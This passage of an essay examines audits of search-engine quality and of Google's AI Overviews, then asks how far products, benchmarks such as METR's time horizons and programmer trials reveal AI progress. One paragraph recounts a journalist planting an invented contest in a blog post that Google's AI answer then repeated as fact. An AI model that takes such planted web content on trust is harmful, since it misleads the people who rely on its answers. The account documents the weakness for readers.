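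The researchers looked for affiliate links, which pay a website a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. Honest reviewers use these links, but they also reward anyone who can get a worthless list of products to the top of the results. The researchers separately classified the websites that appeared most often. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses BM25 to search a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages.

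| | Google (through Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | BM25 (ChatNoir) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Pages identified as reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 4 of 45 | 14 of 62 | 19 of 62 | 1 of 30 |

DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so its column adds little independent evidence.

In the table, BM25, a formula from 1994, seems to avoid spam better than Google, partly because it found fewer reviews, which is what the queries asked for. For every 100 review pages, ChatNoir, which uses BM25, returned 46 pages with affiliate links, Google 54 and Bing 71. This comparison is rough, since some pages with affiliate links aren't reviews, but it removes much of BM25's advantage over Google. Bevendorff and colleagues also point out that spammers design their pages for Google and Bing and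 have no reason to trick ChatNoir.

Pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links, with a correlation of −0.99 between a page's rank and the average number of links. But the researchers found that affiliate links could not predict where an individual page would rank. Each point in the correlation is an average over all the pages at one rank. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual pages, so a mild tendency can produce an almost perfect correlation.

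Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking during the study. Several spam sites vanished after an update, usually within two weeks, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped. The number then rose gradually until the next update. Over the whole period, Google's results improved somewhat on this measure. Bing's improved far more between February and August 2023, when the number on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 per cent, though from a much higher level. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft had acted against spam or whether Google's updates had driven the spammers out of business.

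They also report falling text quality on all the engines, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured quality by dividing the number of different words on a page by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8. Longer pages repeat more words, so they tend to score lower even if they are well written.

The study therefore doesn't support a simple "yes" to the question in its title. Google fairly objected that product reviews are a narrow sample of what people search for. The researchers chose reviews because they considered them particularly vulnerable to spam. Their results show that spam was a serious problem there, but provide little evidence about searches for a train timetable or a medical term.

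### Six queries, and a Russian monitor

The programmer Dan Luu ran a much smaller test in 2023. He entered six queries, including "ad blocker" and "Why do wider tires have better grip?", into five search engines and ChatGPT, and graded the results from Terrible to Great. Google never scored above Bad. Bing got Great for "download firefox" but Terrible for four other queries. Marginalia, a search engine built by one person, did better than both, mostly because it returned fewer scams.

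Luu says his grades are subjective, and he gave the details so that readers could grade the results themselves. He counted advertisements as results, since many users can't tell them apart, and marked scams down heavily. His grades therefore describe the whole page an inexperienced user sees, and Google could get a low grade even if its ranking of ordinary links were excellent. He chose the queries himself, some of them from searches a friend made while setting up a new computer. Even if the six queries had been a random sample, poor results on all of them would be compatible with a true rate of poor results anywhere from about 54 to 100 per cent.

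He thought spam in such results was much worse than ten years earlier, but he had no saved results from that time to compare. He added that he rarely saw the problem himself because of the way he searches. Two people can use the same engine in the same week and disagree about its quality because one has learned to avoid its weaknesses.

A Russian project that monitored search engines for years tracked one kind of clutter, commercial sites in the results for queries with no clear commercial meaning, such as "Thailand". These sites once made up more than half of the results on all the leading engines. In 2014 the project retired the measure because it considered the problem almost solved. Its overall rating for Google later slipped a little, to about the level of 2009 to 2012. The project ranked Yandex, a Russian search engine, first, which may reflect bias or just that Yandex is good at Russian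 queries.

### What outsiders can't collect

Google handles 8.5 billion queries a day (Sanderson, 2024, *A US judge just called Google the 'highest quality search engine'*). A random sample of a few thousand would be plenty for an audit. But only Google has the full list, so outsiders have to choose queries by some other rule, which critics can always object to.

Old results are also hard to find. Sanderson notes that Google doesn't appear to keep copies of its results pages, so he looked in the Internet Archive for saved copies of searches for "hotel". In 2000 the page had two clearly marked advertisements. By 2024 advertisements filled much of the screen, and the ordinary results began near the bottom. Sanderson suggests judging quality by how much advertisements get in the way of finding information. That is a reasonable measure of the product, but it could get worse every year even if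 the ranking of the ordinary results improved.

Collecting new results has become harder too. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has sent altered results pages to suspected rank trackers, programs that record the positions of websites. One tracker reported that 8 per cent of its pages were altered, and another company reported 5 to 20 per cent, depending on the provider. An auditor who did not notice the altered pages could report a change in the results that no user had seen.

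### A better ranker with worse results

The web changes between measurements, which is a more basic problem for all of these audits. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that only 36 per cent of the pages Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still in the results in March 2024. Google completed five major updates during the study, yet the average quality of the websites hardly changed. Either the updates did little, or new low-quality pages cancelled out a large improvement.

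An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 good pages always get into the results for a group of queries. The old ranker lets through one in five spam pages and the new one only one in ten, but meanwhile spammers triple their output.

| | Spam pages on the web | Spam pages that get through | Spam as a share of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, old ranker | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Year 2, old ranker | 300 | 60 | 43% |
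| Year 2, new ranker | 300 | 30 | 27% |

The new ranker is twice as good at rejecting spam, but the share of spam on the live engine still rises from 20 to 27 per cent. Without the new ranker, it would have been 43 per cent. Someone who checks the live engine each year sees only the rise and may conclude that the ranking has got worse. If the spammers then study the new ranker and learn to get one page in five past it, the share goes back to 43 per cent although nobody has made the ranker worse.

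Only the company could separate the two effects, by running both rankers on the same pages on the same day. ChatNoir can't stand in for the old ranker, because it searches a fixed collection that receives no new spam. Spammers target the ranker now in use, so even in the company's test the old one may look better than it would if people still relied on it, much as BM25 did in the product-review study.

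TREC avoids the problem because nobody adds spam to its collection of old newspapers, so its scores don't measure how well a method would handle spam on the live web.

### Audits of AI answers in 2026

Auditors of Google's AI Overviews can check the text as well as the sources. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test them, and reported the results in an article that the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi used OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with reference answers. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 for the most complex answers.

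The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent, a reduction in errors of two-fifths. With so many questions, chance can't explain the difference. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The share of all answers in February that were both correct and fully supported was therefore about

0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.40

and Oumi's own account of the test gives 39 per cent. After the same upgrade, a person who knew the answers would have seen an improvement, and a person who followed the links would have seen a decline.

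The figures for support are less certain. An answer fails if even one of its claims lacks support, and Oumi checked the claims mainly against the passages that Google's links pointed to. It acknowledges that Google may give the model other text. If Gemini 3 used more of this text than Gemini 2 did, the failure rate could rise even if the model made up no more claims than before. Oumi found a third of individual claims unsupported. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims and found only 11 per cent unsupported by the cited pages. The difference may come from the choice of queries or from a looser test of support.

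AI models did the grading in Oumi's test, and people checked only a small sample of the grades. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one that judged whether sources supported the answers, so it stood to benefit from striking results.

Google said that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. Mistakes in the reference answers would have affected both rounds, so they cast more doubt on the 91 per cent figure than on the six-point rise. Google's complaint that the queries are unrealistic is harder to answer, for the same reason as in the product-review study.

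Spammers have already begun to adapt to AI answers. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists and ranked himself first. A day later, Google's AI answer listed him first and cited the contest. Google called most such examples unrealistic searches, as this one was, but the method would also work for someone selling a product.

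An audit of AI Overviews is also weak evidence about other products built on similar models. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. They compared the sources using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across the two lists. For example, two lists of ten that share three sources have a similarity of 3/17, or about 0.18. The average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search, but only 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes both.

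AI Overviews also changed more than ordinary search results when the researchers repeated a query, so one good or bad answer is weak evidence even of how good the next answer to the same query will be.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. One possible reason is cost. Grossman and colleagues describe the model behind Google's AI Overviews as a lightweight version of Gemini, and Google shows these summaries without being asked, on about half of the ordinary queries in their sample.

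## How the record bears on AI forecasting

Many people judge how fast AI is improving from the assistants they use and from economic statistics. The history of search suggests they should be cautious about this. But AI models reach the public differently from ranking methods, so the lesson may not apply in quite the same way.

### The argument from products

The strongest argument for judging AI progress from products starts from incentives. AI companies spend enormous sums and compete for customers, so a company with a model that could do a translator's whole job would have every reason to sell it. If nobody sells one after years of predictions, the most likely explanation is that nobody has one. A company can also train a model to do well on a known benchmark, but customers test products in ways that no developer chose. They make vague requests, leave out files and bring unusual cases,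 and they stop paying if the product fails too often.

Contributors to online forums on AI forecasting made similar arguments in 2025. They pointed out that chatbots still made elementary mistakes in everyday use, that AI hadn't replaced even human translators, and that neither national productivity nor the profits of firms using AI had clearly risen. Some concluded that progress was slow and incremental.

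In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as better language models, from the applications companies build on them and from adoption by people and organisations. These can advance at different speeds. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, even if the methods improve quickly.

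Their distinction counts against using products to judge methods. If we should expect slow adoption whether or not the models are improving fast, slow adoption is little evidence of how fast they are improving. The essay better supports scepticism about benchmarks. A model that passes the bar exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's job, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

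### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to measure capability directly. Its researchers Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50 per cent time horizon, which they find as follows:

1. Skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks, and the researchers record how long each one takes.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.
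4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent.

The curve is an S-shape on a logarithmic scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If, for example, *h* is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 77 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its chance of success is at least 80 per cent only on tasks of 48 minutes or less, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work unsupervised for four hours.

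Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

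The horizons are rough estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, it had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In March, METR said that the choice of tasks often makes the horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

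The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, a rise from two hours to four would become a rise from one to two, which is still one doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain human times and failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

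Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had already passed this easier range by March 2025, so it can't explain why time horizons have doubled so quickly since then.

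Even people who follow these measurements closely can misread them. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March she considered this much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95 per cent interval for the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it was measured on different tasks.

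### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. In a February progress report, METR described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Making harder tasks takes a lot of expert time. Timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this problem is among 60 benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are close together but below the ceiling, they call it stagnated. Their index runs from 0 to 1:

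S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Suppose the best model scores 92 per cent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. With 20 questions, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is 9 percentage points. The gap divided by its standard error, R, is then 0.22, and the saturation score, S, is 0.95, which they class as very high.

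They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. This count depends heavily on their choice of √*n*. In the example, counting all 400 questions would reduce S to 0.38, which is moderate. When they counted every question in the real benchmarks, only 18 per cent stayed in the same category, though the order from least to most saturated changed little. Private test questions didn't seem to protect a benchmark from saturation, but only eight of the benchmarks had them.

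Once a benchmark is saturated, the best score stays level whether or not the models are still improving. The index uses only the gap between scores, so it can't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one on which every model has stopped improving. Search researchers faced the same ambiguity when TREC scores levelled off, and those who blamed a ceiling were wrong.

### Results on real work

Tests on real work support some of the scepticism about benchmarks. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes it studied, all of which had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that scored highest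 on Epoch's own capabilities index.

The speed-up in AI progress may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's November tests included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

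OpenAI has measured how well its agents do research tasks assigned by its own employees. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed without help 46 per cent of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on time horizons are badly misleading. For 80 per cent success, he compares an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours with one of about 12 minutes on real tasks inside OpenAI, a ratio of 133. The ratio is 33 when he matches the models more closely.

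The larger ratio probably exaggerates the gap. Naam converted Epoch AI's index to get 26.7 hours, but METR's own figure for the best public models is about the same at only 50 per cent success, so their 80 per cent horizon must be shorter. An 80 per cent standard is also harsh for real requests, because no model can meet it if more than a fifth of them are too vague for anyone to complete. At 50 per cent, OpenAI's results suggest a horizon of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. That gap is still large enough to cast doubt on reading a 27-hour horizon as a description of office work.

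Naam's more important claim is that performance on real tasks improved far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. But four months is a short time, and employees may give harder tasks to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. If success on a fixed set of real tasks stayed flat for a year while METR's horizon rose tenfold, the sceptics would have a strong case that the horizon measures something narrow.

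### Trials with programmers

METR has also tested how AI tools affect their users' work. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers thought AI had cut the time by about 20 per cent, so even after using the tools they were wrong about the direction of the effect.

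In the next trial, which began in August 2025, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem the first trial had largely avoided. METR reported in February 2026 that between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for this reason, and that one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Holding back tasks can make the measured saving too low. Suppose AI saves no time on seven of a programmer's ten equally long tasks and four-fifths of the time on the other three. The true saving is 24 per cent, but if the programmer holds back those three tasks, the trial finds no saving.

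| METR study | Comparison | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | AI allowed or not | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| Trial from August 2025, 10 returning programmers | AI allowed or not | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Trial from August 2025, 47 new programmers | AI allowed or not | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | Newer model or older model | 1.8 times as fast |

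METR considers the later trial's results very weak evidence of the size of the benefit, and thinks they are probably too low. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first trial is a reason not to take such estimates at face value.

The latest follow-up, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a model-training program with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that a better model helps people more on this task, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task also has a precise numerical goal, which suits current models.

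### How far AI resembles search

The closest parallel between search and AI is that companies in both fields have kept systems unreleased. Google held back a learned ranker in 2008, and AI companies in 2026 use models internally that the public can't use. These companies also control the evidence about their progress. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The absence of a product is therefore weaker evidence that a company lacks the capability to build it.

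The work of fitting a new technique into an organisation can also keep some of its benefits from showing up in products. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output. With AI agents, review was the bottleneck because colleagues took longer to check the code and asked for more revisions. Someone who counted only finished software would have underestimated what the tools could do.

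When companies hold back products because of rare errors, steady progress can look like a stall followed by a leap. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99 per cent of the time finishes 61 per cent of jobs without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes 95 per cent. A company might sell only the second agent, so customers would see nothing and then a finished product. But reliability is part of capability, so if hospitals don't use an agent because it fails too often, its absence correctly indicates that it isn't good enough for hospitals.

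However, weak benchmarks and contamination can make scores rise faster than real ability, as with the weak baselines and public relevance judgments in search. This is a reason to give products more weight as a check on scores. METR's tasks are better protected from contamination than most, since about 85 per cent of them were private in March 2026.

People can give hard problems directly to the model behind an AI assistant, which makes assistants a better indicator of progress than search engines. This mainly helps users who bring difficult tasks and can check the answers. Someone who only asks an assistant to shorten emails may miss a large advance, just as users of search engines missed better rankings. Free features may also run on smaller models than the company's best.

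API access makes a bigger difference, because outsiders can send the same tasks to each new model and compare the results. Nobody outside Google could do that with its old rankers. Some outsiders get access before release. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. When models are open to such testing, outsiders have much less need to infer capability from the product's appearance.

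New models also reach the public quickly. METR recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, and they were public by 9 November. When release is faster, the absence of a product is stronger evidence that a company lacks the capability. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company has some capability, and a year passes without a product that uses it. The chance falls to 41 per cent (0.7 / 1.7) if companies bring 30 per cent of such capabilities to market within a year, and to 17 per cent (0.2 / 1.2) if they bring 80 per cent.

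But even a short delay can hide a lot when progress is fast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest unreleased model has a horizon about three times (2^(6/3.6)) as long as that of a model released six months late. During TREC's best years, search scores rose by about 12 per cent a year, so the same delay would have hidden a gain of about 6 per cent. AI products therefore lag by fewer months than search engines did, but may be further behind in capability.

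### Three views of autumn 2026

Different sources from late 2026 give very different impressions of AI progress. In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent from a year before, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Someone who followed only this figure would conclude that AI was making little difference, and might also conclude that its progress had slowed.

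METR's November report shows task lengths growing tenfold a year, but OpenAI's own agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that employees gave them. Someone who read only the report might expect AI to take over most software work within months.

The most dramatic evidence of AI progress comes from unreleased models. The problem called 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in computer science relied, was that any method's running time must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October without human input. The exponent in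 the method's running time grows more slowly than *n*, which refutes the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI also refuted it that month, with a machine-checked proof.

The 3-SAT result shows that a model could find the algorithm, and disappointing evidence from products doesn't change that. A customer using Anthropic's public assistant on 16 October could not have told from it that an internal model had just done so. But the result alone doesn't show that AI can now do everything a scientist can. Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones their models tried and failed to solve. A computer can also check the proof, but it can't check the design of a useful evaluation in the same way.

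The economic figure is compatible with both of the others. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of workers who account for 2 per cent of the economy's output. If all the extra work were useful, total output per hour would rise by 2 per cent. If review and other bottlenecks made only half of it useful, and the change took two years, it would add about half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons. A new algorithm for 3-SAT also adds almost nothing to measured output when it appears. The 2.1 per cent figure is evidence against a very large economic effect so far, but it is weak evidence of whether AI models are progressing quickly or slowly.

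### When economic effects are the thing to forecast

A defender of the argument from products can reply that many forecasts are about economic effects. A finance ministry predicting tax revenue, or a union predicting job losses, has little use for the date when a model first solves a famous problem. Output per hour is part of the outcome they want to predict, so the objection that it's a poor indicator of capability doesn't apply to their forecasts. The delays in search and the review bottleneck in software support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that economic effects can arrive well after the technique.

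This reply works best for near-term forecasts. Next year's productivity will depend heavily on tools that firms are already adopting, so current statistics are a sensible starting point. A forecast for ten years ahead depends more on what models can do by then, and today's output figures are weak evidence of that.

Other forecasts don't depend on customers, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research without ever selling it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The company expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments. METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. Even for people who saw the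 evidence in full, much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders would need repeated measurements from inside the companies to settle whether such an acceleration is happening, because US productivity growth could stay near 2 per cent for some time either way.
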